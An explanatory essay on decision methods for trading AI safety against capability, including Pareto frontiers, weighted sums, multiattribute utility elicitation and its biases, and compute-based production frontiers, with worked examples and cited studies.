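# Weighted sums and trade-off frontiers in decisions between AI safety and capability

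## What is being chosen, and how options are compared

Companies that develop advanced AI systems regularly have to choose between capability, meaning what a system can do for its users, and safety, meaning how well the developer has guarded against serious harm from the system. Improving one often means giving up some of the other, or taking more time. Engineers, economists and decision analysts have two broad ways of choosing between conflicting goals. A developer can give each goal a weight and take the option with the highest weighted total. Or the developer can first find the options for which no alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on another, and then pick one of those, often by setting a limit on risk. Alfaris treats these as the two fundamental approaches to the subject in *Multiobjective Optimization (II)*, a lecture for engineering students at the Massachusetts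 Institute of Technology.

### Three decisions

AI developers face the trade-off in at least three places. One is the division of compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that AI work runs on. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single company that splits its compute between capability research to make models stronger, safety research to make them less likely to cause harm, and serving customers. The shares add up to one, so any extra compute for safety comes out of capability research or customer service. Gan assumes a starting split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, sketch what public disclosures of such a split might look like. In their example, capability research normally takes 66 percent of compute.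 Under a deliberate slowdown it takes 20 percent, and customers get 51 percent.

Developers face another decision after a language model has learned from a large body of text, when they train it further to give useful answers and refuse dangerous requests. If they push hard on refusals, the model may also start refusing harmless questions or lose some skill. Researchers use the term "safety tax" or "alignment tax" for the capability, money or time a developer gives up to make a system safer. Sometimes a coefficient in the training code sets the trade-off by fixing how heavily a harmful answer weighs against a helpful one.

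The developer also decides when to release a finished model, and to whom. It can open the model to everyone at once, start with a small group of vetted users, or keep it in-house until more safeguards are ready. Waiting allows more testing, but users go without the model in the meantime and a rival may release one first.

These decisions affect each other, because how a company divides its budget partly determines when it reaches a given level of capability. In Gan's scenario, a company running at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. If the company halves the share of compute it gives to capability research, it takes about 22 months. The delay is only about four months because Gan assumes that halving research compute cuts the pace by less than a third, and that the company's total compute keeps doubling every six months.

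### Attributes, dominance and the frontier

An attribute is a measured quality on which the developer compares options. With two attributes, each option $x$ has a pair of scores $(c(x), s(x))$, where $c$ is capability, $s$ is safety, and higher is better for both. The feasible set contains all the pairs that the developer can reach. Marler and Arora (2004), in *Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering*, distinguish the "design space" (here budgets, training settings and release dates) from the space of scores that those designs lead to. This distinction is useful because two quite different plans can lead to the same pair of scores.

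Suppose a developer has a finished model and four release plans, each with made-up scores for capability and safety. The capability score measures how much of the model's usefulness reaches users within a year, and the safety score measures how well the plan guards against serious harm. On each scale, the worst of the four plans scores 0 and the best scores 100, so a 0 for safety does not mean certain disaster.

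| Release plan | What the developer does | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | Opens the model to everyone at once | 100 | 0 |
| Staged release | Starts with vetted users and widens access as safeguards pass their tests | 45 | 45 |
| Hold for full safeguards | Keeps the model in-house until every planned safeguard works | 0 | 100 |
| Clumsy staged plan | Also widens access in steps, but with slower steps and weaker checks | 40 | 40 |

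One option dominates another if it scores at least as high on every attribute and strictly higher on at least one. In symbols, $x$ dominates $y$ when

$$c(x) \ge c(y), \qquad s(x) \ge s(y), \qquad \text{with at least one strict inequality.}$$

Staged release dominates the clumsy staged plan because it scores 45 on both attributes, while the clumsy plan scores 40 on both. Someone who cares only about these two attributes has no reason to choose the clumsy plan. An option is efficient if no feasible option dominates it. The other three plans are all efficient, because switching from any one of them to another lowers the score on one attribute. The efficient options together form the trade-off frontier, which much of the literature calls the Pareto frontier, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

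Dominance removes only the clumsy plan and leaves three others, which differ greatly. Branke, Deb and colleagues point out in *Multiobjective Optimization* that the efficient options are all equally desirable mathematically, and that a person has to supply the preferences that single one out.

The shape of the frontier matters for some methods of choosing, but the terms for it are confusing. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. Economists usually plot goods, so more is better on both axes, and their textbook frontier bulges away from the origin. The set under that frontier is convex, although the curve is concave. Engineers usually minimise. Marler and Arora, for instance, write the general problem as making every objective as small as possible. If an engineer plots the same options as harm against lost capability, the frontier sags toward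 the origin, and the engineer calls it a convex curve.

The frontier has a non-convex stretch wherever an efficient option lies on the worse side of a straight line between two feasible options. This test works whichever way the axes run. Staged release, at (45, 45), is an example. The line from release now at (100, 0) to the full hold at (0, 100) passes through (50, 50), which would beat staged release on both attributes. Staged release is still efficient because none of the developer's plans scores (50, 50), but weighted sums can miss options in this position.

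### What the decision maker has to supply

A weighted sum multiplies each attribute by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$V(x) = w_c\,c(x) + w_s\,s(x), \qquad w_c,\, w_s \ge 0.$$

Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, and it works as an exchange rate. If $w_s$ is twice $w_c$, the developer is willing to give up to two points of capability for one point of safety, whether safety is at 5 or at 95. It is hard to get people to state such weights, and asking for them in advance adds another problem. Marler and Arora observe that a decision maker who states preferences in advance must quantify them before seeing any options, and is therefore expressing opinions about the options they expect to see.

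Branke and colleagues use a hotel example to argue against fixing a combined score before the alternatives are known. A traveller might choose a one-star room for 70 euros over a no-star room for 20, but four stars for 250 euros over five for 300. The extra star costs 50 euros both times, so a fixed price per star would have to be above 50 to explain the first choice and below 50 to explain the second. The example seems to count only against a constant rate, though, because a traveller could say in advance that the first star is worth 80 euros and the fifth only 30, and both choices would follow. Scores with curved value scales like these belong to multiattribute utility, which builds a score from a decision maker's stated preferences without requiring a plain sum of the raw attributes. This is partly why Cordone's University of Milan lecture *Paretian preference (2)* keeps it separate from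 the weighted sum method.

A developer who maps the frontier first can see the available trades. In the example, moving from release now to staged release gives up 55 points of capability and gains 45 points of safety. Moving from staged release to the full hold gives up another 45 points of capability and gains 55 of safety. The developer can judge these two trades without a general theory of how much safety is worth, but still has to judge them, and has to work out several options in order to use one.

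Instead of choosing an option directly, the developer can use the constraint method, which sets a minimum for one attribute and maximizes the other subject to that minimum. Branke and colleagues warn that limits set without knowing the options may leave none feasible. For example, if the developer required at least 60 for both capability and safety, none of the four plans would qualify.

The same thing could happen with real proposals. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, examines two limits together. One is a ceiling on hazard, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed such a ceiling for each leading company, with 1 percent a month as an example. The other is a deadline, the maximum number of months by which any capability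 milestone may slip. A company that promises to meet both limits cannot know in advance whether it will be able to, because that depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. Even a low monthly ceiling can also allow a high total risk. The paper's scenario lets development last up to 30 months, and a company that stayed at 1 percent a month for that long would run a total risk of about 26 percent.

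There is still a case for committing early, because a developer who first sees the whole frontier, with revenue attached to every point, can pick the convenient option and find reasons afterwards. Early commitment may also have little downside. In Gan's simulations, fixing constant compute shares before anyone knows how well safety research works makes outcomes only slightly worse, unless the safety work also speeds up capability. This is some evidence for fixed budgets, but weaker evidence for fixed exchange rates, which Gan did not test.

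The two families of methods overlap because a weighted sum can also be used to find options on the frontier. An analyst runs it many times with different positive weights, each run returns an efficient option, and the results trace out part of the frontier. The weights don't represent anyone's preferences in this case, and the decision maker chooses among the options at the end. A company that says it "weighted" safety and capability could mean either that it set weights to reflect its priorities or that it varied them to find options to choose from.

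### What the safety score measures

"Safety" can refer to several different measurements. One is effort, such as the share of compute that goes to safety research. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI, which means making it pursue the goals its developers intend. Gan reports, from Anthropic's figures, that about 6 percent of that company's research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. The two percentages have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

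Effort is an attractive measure because outsiders can check it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among three measures intended for the public, and Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's explanation that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But Anthropic also cautioned, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute does not directly show how much work goes into it.

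Safety can also mean a low probability of catastrophe, which is closer to what people care about but much harder to know. Effort doesn't reduce that probability at a steady rate. Gan assumes that doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent makes safety knowledge grow only about a fifth faster. The probabilities also rest on judgment. Gan uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and repeats the analysis with 25 percent. Shifting compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the risk by 24 percentage points to 51 percent in the first case and by 11 points to 14 percent in the second, although customers give up the same amount in both.

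Another possible measure is a test score, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. Developers can easily repeat such a test on every new version, but it covers only the kinds of request that its designers thought of. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, a paper on decision analysis, lists five properties of a good attribute: it should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. A compute share does well on being operational but badly on being direct, and the probability of catastrophe is roughly the opposite.

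The choice of measure can change the answer, and it affects some methods more than others. Let $H$ be cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole period of danger. The probability of catastrophe is then

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}.$$

Cutting the hazard $H$ from 2 to 1 lowers the probability $P$ from 86 to 63 percent, while cutting $H$ from 1 to 0 lowers $P$ to zero. With a fixed weight on $H$, the two cuts count equally, but with a fixed weight on $P$, the second counts nearly three times as much as the first. Two developers with the same information can therefore rank plans differently because one scores hazard and the other scores probability. The efficient options are the same on either scale, because dominance depends only on the order of the scores. A ceiling on $H$ also translates exactly into a ceiling on $P$.

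Switching from probability to effort is a bigger change, because it can alter the order of the options as well as their spacing. The clumsy staged plan may occupy more safety researchers than the well-run one because it is clumsy. If the developer scores safety by effort, the clumsy plan then scores higher on safety than staged release and joins the frontier.

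## Turning safety and capability into one score

After choosing how to measure capability and safety, a developer still needs a rule for combining the two numbers. The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard procedure in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. An analyst asks the decision maker about hypothetical choices, many of them gambles, and builds a score that agrees with the answers. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives two properties that make such a score useful. A preferred outcome always gets a higher score, and when outcomes are uncertain, the best plan is the one with the highest expected score, which is the average of its possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Release decisions need the second property because nobody knows at release exactly how safe a model will turn out to be.

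### The analyst's questions

Keeney had already used the procedure at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, an engineering consultancy that earned about 25 million dollars in fees in 1973. In *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975), he goes through the answers of one executive, Keshavan Nair.

Keeney and Nair started with twelve attributes that the company's planning committee had listed in 1972 and checked whether better measures existed. They settled on ten, each with a range of levels that could realistically occur. Retained earnings, the profit kept in the business, ran from 0 to 8 percent of fees. For staff qualifications, they first considered a range from only bachelor's degrees to only doctorates, but narrowed it because the company could not have existed in anything like its current form at either extreme. An AI developer similarly has to decide how bad an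 outcome the bottom of its safety scale should represent.

Two tests of independence come next. A pair of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if the trade-offs between the two do not depend on the levels of the rest. This condition failed at Woodward-Clyde when Keeney and Nair tried splitting salaries into three attributes, one for each staff group. For reasons of fairness, the amount of retained earnings that Nair would give up to raise the most junior group's pay depended on how large a rise the senior groups were getting, so Keeney and Nair went back to a single attribute for salaries. An AI developer might run into the same problem if it added its lead over rivals as a third attribute, since it might give up more capability for safety when the lead is comfortable.

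With only two attributes, no third can interfere, and the condition that matters is utility independence. Safety is utility independent of capability if the developer's preferences among gambles on safety stay the same at every fixed level of capability. To test this, the analyst might offer the developer a choice between a certain safety score of 45 and a coin toss between 0 and 100. The condition fails if the developer takes the coin toss for a weak model but the certain 45 for a powerful one. Such a switch is quite plausible, because failed safeguards on a powerful model can do more damage. The analyst would then have to redefine the attributes or use a more complicated formula.

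The analyst then draws a utility curve for each attribute, with 0 for the worst level in the range and 1 for the best. Nair thought retained earnings of 2 percent for certain were as good as an even chance of 0 or 8 percent, so 2 percent has a utility of 0.5. Nair also judged 4 percent for certain equal to an even chance of 2 or 8 percent, which gives 4 percent a utility of 0.75. Keeney checked the curve by asking Nair to compare 4 percent for certain with a three-in-four chance of 8 percent and a one-in-four chance of 0. Nair was indifferent, which matched the curve.

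Finally, the analyst needs a scaling constant for each attribute, which sets how much its curve counts in the total. Nair said that moving the retirement plan from its worst level to its best was worth the same as raising retained earnings from 0 to 3 percent. Since 3 percent had a utility of 0.66, the constant for the retirement plan had to be 0.66 times the constant for retained earnings. Comparisons like this give only the ratios. To get the actual sizes, Keeney asked Nair to compare two options:

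- retained earnings at their best level and everything else at its worst, for certain;
- a gamble with probability $p$ of everything at its best, and otherwise everything at its worst.

Nair was indifferent at $p = 0.67$, which makes 0.67 the constant for retained earnings. The ten constants then added up to 4.505.

### Adding and multiplying

The sum of the constants determines the formula. Write $c$ and $s$ for the utilities of capability and safety, both between 0 and 1. Keeney's survey includes the result that if each attribute is utility independent of the other, the overall score $u$ has one of two forms. The additive form is

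$$u = k_c\,c + k_s\,s, \qquad k_c + k_s = 1,$$

and the multiplicative form is

$$1 + k\,u = (1 + k\,k_c\,c)(1 + k\,k_s\,s), \qquad 1 + k = (1 + k\,k_c)(1 + k\,k_s).$$

An option with the best level of both attributes scores 1. If the two constants add up to 1, they account for all of that score and the additive form holds. If they add up to less than 1, having both attributes at a high level is worth something extra, and $k$ is positive. If they add up to more than 1, each attribute partly makes up for the lack of the other, and $k$ is between −1 and 0.

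Take the four release plans from the earlier example, with their scores divided by 100. To keep things simple, assume that the utility curves are straight lines, so that a certain 0.45 is worth the same as a 45 percent chance of 1 and a 55 percent chance of 0. Suppose the developer judges the best capability with the worst safety to be as good as a 0.2 chance of the best on both, with the worst on both otherwise. This makes $k_c = 0.2$. If it gives the same answer for safety, the constants add up to 0.4, which rules out the additive form. Solving $1 + k = (1 + 0.2k)^2$ gives $k = 15$, and the multiplicative form becomes

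$$u = 0.2\,c + 0.2\,s + 0.6\,cs.$$

| Release plan | Capability term | Safety term | Joint term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Staged release | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Hold for full safeguards | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Clumsy staged plan | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Staged release scores highest, although no weighted sum of the same safety and capability scores would select it. Even the clumsy plan beats both extremes, because the joint term is zero whenever either attribute is at its worst. The exchange rate also depends on the starting point. The developer would give up about four points of capability for one of safety when starting from release now, but about four points of safety for one of capability when starting from the full hold.

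If the developer gives the same answer to both questions, staged release wins for any answer below about 0.40, not only 0.2. At 0.5 the formula is a plain sum, and staged release loses, scoring 0.45 while the two extremes each score 0.50.

The main disagreement here is whether safety and capability complement each other or can substitute for each other. Woodward-Clyde's constants added up to far more than 1 because its planning committee thought that a company with high retained earnings could take care of its other goals later. An AI developer might argue similarly that revenue from a capable model will pay for safety work later. It would then answer the lottery questions with something like 0.7, and staged release would lose, 0.55 to 0.70. The argument gets weaker as the period gets longer. Nair's answer was 0.75 when the attributes described a single year and 0.67 when they described three-year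 averages, because a company can make up for one bad year more easily than for three. After an AI catastrophe, there may be no later period in which to make up for the harm.

A quicker way to test whether a plain sum fits is to ask the developer to choose between two coin tosses. The first gives either the best on both attributes or the worst on both. The second gives either the best capability with the worst safety, or the reverse. Ha and Haddawy (1997), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, note that the additive form holds exactly when preferences among gambles depend only on the separate chances for each attribute. Each attribute has an even chance of being at its best in both tosses, so a developer with an additive score would be indifferent. The developer in the example would strongly prefer the first toss, which has an expected score of 0.5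 against 0.2. Anyone who finds this preference absurd for a decision about catastrophe should not use these constants.

### Why a weight needs a range

Scaling constants are also called swing weights, because each one reflects the value of a swing from the worst level in an attribute's range to the best. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) contrasts them with importance weights, which people assign by judging how much an attribute matters in general.

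Suppose the worst plan carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and the best plan 1 percent. Moving from 0 to 100 on the safety scale then removes 19 percentage points of risk. If the worst plan carries only a 2 percent chance, the same move removes one point. A developer who gives safety twice the weight of capability in both cases values removing a percentage point of risk nineteen times as highly in the second case. An analyst therefore can't interpret "safety is twice as important as capability" without knowing the range each scale covers.

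When an analyst rescales an attribute to a narrower range, its weight has to shrink in proportion, or the decision can reverse. Suppose the developer uses a plain sum with equal weights, so the full hold beats staged release by 50 to 45. The developer then drops the option of releasing at once. The highest remaining capability score is 45 and the lowest remaining safety score is 40, so the analyst stretches both scales to run from 0 to 100. Staged release now scores 100 on capability and about 8 on safety. With equal weights, it beats the full hold by 54 to 50, though neither plan has changed. The capability scale now covers 45 of the old points and the safety scale 60, so the weights should be about 0.43 and 0.57. With those weights, the full hold wins by 57 to 48.

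### When a plain sum is exactly right

A developer doesn't need to elicit weights if it measures both safety and usefulness as the probability of catastrophe averted. Safety is the risk it averts by making its own AI less dangerous, and usefulness is the risk from other causes that its AI averts, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Both are in percentage points, so their sum is the total risk averted, and the weights are equal because a catastrophe is equally bad whatever causes it. A safeguard that averts one point of risk from the developer's own AI is therefore not worth having if it reduces usefulness by more than one point.

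The developer has to avoid counting the same catastrophe twice, which it can do by assigning each possible catastrophe to whichever cause occurs first. Adding two independent probabilities $p$ and $q$ overstates the total, which is $p + q - pq$. The error is small for risks of 2 and 3 percent, where the true total is 4.94 percent rather than 5. For risks of 40 and 50 percent, the sum is 90 percent but the true total is 70. Expected harm is easier to handle. If the total harm is the harm that the deployment causes minus the harm that it prevents, the expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. The same is true of life-years gained and lost.

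Suppose that, in the release example, moving from 0 to 100 on either scale averted two percentage points of catastrophe risk. Release now and the full hold would each avert 2.0 points more than a plan at the bottom of both scales, and staged release would avert 1.8. Staged release would then be the worse choice, and a multiplicative formula that ranked it first would be wrong. A developer using these measures should also answer the lottery questions with 0.5, because the best level on one attribute averts half as much as the best on both. If it answers 0.2, either it cares about something that the two probabilities leave out or it has not thought its answers through.

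A developer's idea of usefulness is likely to include revenue and everyday benefits to users. These aren't measured in the same unit as the probability of catastrophe, so someone has to state an exchange rate.

### Errors in stated weights

People tend to adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range of an attribute and compared the change in people's weights with the change the theory requires. Their index is 0 if people do not adjust the weight and 1 if they adjust it fully. Monat reports that their results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34. The bias was smaller when the experimenters inferred the weights with a regression procedure than when people stated the ratios between them.

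The wording of the question makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested three ways of asking in two experiments. When people rated importance directly, the index was only 0.12, according to Monat's review. It was 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people made explicit trade-offs between attributes. Fischer attributes this to people paying more attention to ranges when a question makes them compare values across attributes.

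Even an index of 0.62 can be too low to prevent a bad choice. Monat describes a car buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost between 15,900 and 16,100 dollars. If the buyer ignores this narrow range, the cheapest car wins with 7.0 points out of 10, and the most expensive, which is the best on everything else, gets 3.0. Adjusting fully for the range cuts the weight on price to 0.179, and the most expensive car wins easily. But with Monat's weights for an index of 0.62, the cheapest car still wins, by about 5.1 points to 4.9.

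Monat's solution is to stop rescaling. The decision maker fixes the ends of each scale from experience or imagination, regardless of which options are available, and then uses ordinary importance weights. This would have prevented the reversal in the release example, because dropping an option would not have moved the ends of the scales. But it seems to work only if the decision maker's sense of importance happens to match the ends they picked. That may be reasonable for the price of a car, but few people have a settled idea of the best and worst levels of safety for releasing an AI model.

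How finely an analyst divides the objectives can also change their weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, divided three objectives into three, four, five or six attributes and asked people to weight them. People gave an objective significantly more weight when it was presented in more detail. This happened with several weighting methods, though somewhat less with those that derived weights from judgments of whole options. A company that lists misuse, loss of control and theft of the model separately, but has one line for capability, could therefore give safety more weight than it intended. If it instead has one line for safety and separate lines for coding, science and revenue, it could give capability too much weight.

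In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) suggest that people start with equal weights for all attributes and adjust them too little. Suppose a developer thinks safety and capability each deserve half the weight, but the list contains three safety attributes and one capability attribute. Equal weights would give safety 75 percent. If the developer adjusts only halfway toward 50 percent, safety ends up with 62.5 percent. Jacobi and Hobbs use a model of this kind to estimate the bias and correct for it.

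Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, dispute that the splitting experiments show what individuals do, because averages over large groups tend towards even weights and don't describe any particular person. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* later found in an experiment that dividing an attribute could raise or lower its weight. One explanation it gives is that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes and only partly how strongly they prefer one to another. So a developer can't safely correct for splitting by taking a standard amount off the weight of the longer list. It would do better to ask again with a different list and see whether the weights change.

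*Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) reviews other errors that bear on AI. People give too much weight to proxies, which are attributes that stand in for what they care about, such as a power plant's emissions in place of the effects on health. The share of compute that goes to safety research is one such proxy. People may also shift weights, knowingly or not, to favour an option they already prefer. A company that wants to release a model could raise the weight on capability, or overestimate how much risk from other sources the model will avert. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider all such motivational biases hard to correct, and found that analysts' methods for reducing them were almost entirely untested.

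*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) identifies twelve errors that make it harder to work out how much of one objective should compensate for a loss on another. Keeney had met several such problems at Woodward-Clyde decades earlier. The 1972 planning committee had set its weights without explicitly considering the ranges, and had used an additive score that was unsuitable for choices under uncertainty and could not handle overlap between the objectives. The company's directors still thought this version was a big improvement on discussing their goals informally.

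### Checks and partial answers

Analysts usually respond to these errors by asking for the same information in more than one way. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend against direct ratings of importance, and report that most analysts use swing weights and check them against a few explicit trade-offs. The analyst can also work out what the finished score implies and ask whether the decision maker agrees. In the release example, the formula implies that staged release is as good as a gamble with a 30 percent chance of the best on both attributes and a 70 percent chance of the worst on both. If the developer would refuse to swap staged release for that gamble, at least one of its earlier answers needs to change.

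There is some evidence that scores of this type can match people's judgments. Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem used the answers of twenty US Air Force pilots to score how safe it would be to land an aircraft, given the cloud ceiling, the visibility and the fuel left at touchdown. Each pilot also chose the better situation in each of forty pairs, and Yntema and Klem found that these choices agreed satisfactorily with the scores. But the pilots had landed aircraft many times in different conditions. Nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes, so a developer's answers could be consistent with each other and still be poorly informed.

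A developer may also not need to answer every question. Ha and Haddawy propose eliciting preferences a little at a time. Their program removes the plans ruled out by the user's answers so far, then picks the trade-off question expected to eliminate the most remaining plans. It stops when the user is happy with the list. They tried it on the treatment of deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot.

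In the release example, the developer may not need exact lottery answers. If its utility curves are straight lines and each attribute is utility independent of the other, staged release beats both extremes whenever both answers are below about 0.27. A developer that cannot choose between 0.1 and 0.25 can therefore still prefer staged release to either extreme. It would have to think harder about its answers if they were nearer 0.4.

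Comparing plans by their average on each attribute works for additive scores but can mislead for multiplicative ones. Tossing a coin between release now and the full hold gives an average of 50 on each attribute, while staged release gets 45 on each. This would rule out staged release under an additive score, but under the multiplicative score staged release gets 0.30 and the coin toss has an expected score of only 0.20. Ha and Haddawy give a similar counterexample and conclude that an analyst can rule out plans by comparing attributes one at a time only if the score is additive or the attributes vary independently.

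In *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (1999), Ha and Haddawy let people compare whole options instead. Each statement that one option is at least as good as another limits the possible values of the constants. If no constants fit all the statements, the method detects that the person has been inconsistent, but Ha and Haddawy leave open how to tell which statement is wrong.

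### Use in decisions about AI

Formal elicitation of this kind appears to be rare in decisions about deploying AI. A close example is the model in Lehner and Yeo's *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025). The paper comes from the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit that does research for the government. Its main case is a clinic deciding whether its doctors should use AI to help find cancer in medical images. Lehner and Yeo used illustrative numbers rather than eliciting them from a real clinic.

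In their example, the AI raises the expected value of the diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40. But the clinic also cares about who gets the blame. If a doctor misses a cancer because of the AI, the clinic loses an extra 30 points, and there is an 80 percent chance that a review will uncover the AI's part in the error. If the AI finds a cancer that the doctor would have missed, the clinic gains an extra 5 points, but there is only a 1 percent chance that anyone will notice. After these adjustments, using the AI is worth about 0.15 to the clinic, less than the 0.18 it gets without the AI, so a clinic that followed its own score would turn down the AI even though it makes patients better off.

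Lehner and Yeo think that analysts could elicit the values with forced choices, such as asking whether a clinic would accept one extra miss caused by the AI in return for finding three extra cancers, and if not, four. They are much more doubtful about asking experts for the probabilities, because experts tend to overestimate their own accuracy and to believe afterwards that they would have avoided the AI's mistakes. The developer of an advanced model could have the opposite incentive, to favor the AI, because it would earn the revenue from an early release while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Even if analysts questioned its executives carefully, they could get a consistent score that gives safety too little weight from the public's point of view.

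## Deriving a trade-off frontier from scarce compute

The scores for the four release plans were made up, so they don't show why a developer can't have more of both safety and capability. Economists answer this kind of question with a production possibility frontier, which shows the most of one good that a producer can make for each amount of the other. To derive it, they start with the producer's inputs, such as workers, money or compute, and write down a production function for each good, which gives the amount of the good that each amount of input yields. The result is a trade-off frontier like the one in the release example, but its position and shape follow from the scarcity of the inputs.

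### From a compute budget to a curve

Suppose a developer has one unit of compute. It puts a share $x$ into capability research and the remaining $1-x$ into safety research. With production functions $f$ for capability and $g$ for safety, it gets

$$c = f(x), \qquad s = g(1-x),$$

and varying $x$ from 0 to 1 traces out the frontier. A developer that leaves chips idle or runs badly designed experiments ends up inside the curve.

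The opportunity cost of capability is the safety that the developer gives up to get it. For small changes, this cost is the steepness of the frontier:

$$\frac{ds}{dc} = -\frac{g'(1-x)}{f'(x)}.$$

The marginal rate of transformation, as economists call it, is the safety that a little more compute would produce divided by the capability that the same compute would produce. If the last 1 percent of compute could add either two points of safety or four points of capability, gaining a point of capability means giving up half a point of safety.

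To choose a point on the frontier, the developer also needs preferences. An indifference curve joins the combinations of safety and capability that the developer finds equally good, and its steepness is the amount of safety the developer would give up for one more point of capability. If the developer would give up three points of safety for that gain but would lose only one by moving along the frontier, it should move compute into capability research. It should stop when the two rates are equal, which happens where an indifference curve just touches the frontier.

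If $c = \sqrt{x}$ and $s = \sqrt{1-x}$, then $c^2 + s^2 = 1$, so the frontier is a quarter circle. A developer that uses a weighted sum has straight indifference curves and does best by splitting its compute in proportion to the squares of the weights. If it gives safety twice the weight of capability, it puts 80 percent of its compute into safety. Gan derives the same rule for three uses of compute. If capability research, safety research and customers have values in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1, capability research gets four sixths of the compute and the other two get one sixth each.

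### How returns set the shape

The square root describes diminishing returns, because quadrupling the compute doubles the output. With $c = x^2$ and $s = (1-x)^2$, returns are increasing, because doubling the compute quadruples the output. The table lists capability first and safety second.

| Share of compute for capability | Diminishing returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
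| 25% | (0.50, 0.87) | (0.06, 0.56) |
| 50% | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 75% | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.56, 0.06) |
| 100% | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

With diminishing returns, the curve bows outward. A developer that uses all its compute for capability research can move a quarter of it to safety, losing 0.13 of capability and gaining 0.50 of safety. Each further quarter loses more capability and gains less safety. With increasing returns, the curve bows inward. The same first move loses 0.44 of capability and gains only 0.06 of safety, and an even split gives (0.25, 0.25), below the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) of the straight line between the two extremes. If output were proportional to compute, the frontier would be that straight line.

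On an inward curve, the point where the two rates match can be the worst choice instead of the best. With equal weights, they match at the even split, which scores 0.5, while either extreme scores 1. The multiplicative score from the lottery questions, which rewards having both attributes, is also higher at the extremes (0.20) than at the even split (0.14). A developer that multiplied capability by safety would still choose the even split, since each extreme would score zero. Increasing returns therefore favour specialising only if the developer can accept having almost none of one good.

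Alternating between safety and capability may also get around the problem. If returns increase because some experiments need a very large number of chips at once, the developer can put all its compute into safety for half the year and into capability for the other half. It gets half of each maximum, or (0.5, 0.5). This doesn't work if returns increase because each discovery makes the next one easier, since each field still gets only half of the year's compute.

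The frontier's shape also depends on the scale used for the scores. Raising every score in the middle column to the fourth power produces the right-hand column, because $(\sqrt{x})^4 = x^2$. The budgets and the efficient options are the same in both. Whether the frontier bows outward or inward is therefore informative only if the scale is meaningful in itself, as with expected deaths or money.

Fixed costs can make part of the frontier bend inward even where returns otherwise diminish. Suppose safety research achieves nothing until it has 20 percent of the compute, and then shows diminishing returns up to a score of 1. Capability is still $\sqrt{x}$. A developer that spends 21 percent on safety scores about 0.89 on capability and 0.11 on safety. At the same capability score, the straight line between the results of spending nothing and 40 percent on safety gives a safety score of about 0.25,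 so the frontier lies inside this line just past the threshold. The developer therefore has good reason to avoid spending only a token amount on safety.

### Inputs with fixed costs or increasing returns

Training a frontier model is the clearest fixed cost on the capability side. An older report from CNAS, an American security think tank, warned that rising training costs might leave only a few companies at the frontier. It also expected existing capabilities to spread quickly as they became cheaper. A company that can afford only half of a frontier training run may get a useful model, but not one that leads the field. If it values capability mainly for the lead, its returns jump when its spending reaches the cost of a full run.

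AI that helps with AI research is another possible source. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company delegates a growing share of development to its own systems, which is speeding up its work. A lab that puts more compute into capability research gets better research tools sooner, which raises the return on the compute it uses afterwards. The same tools can also help safety researchers, so the effect on the frontier depends on which field gains more.

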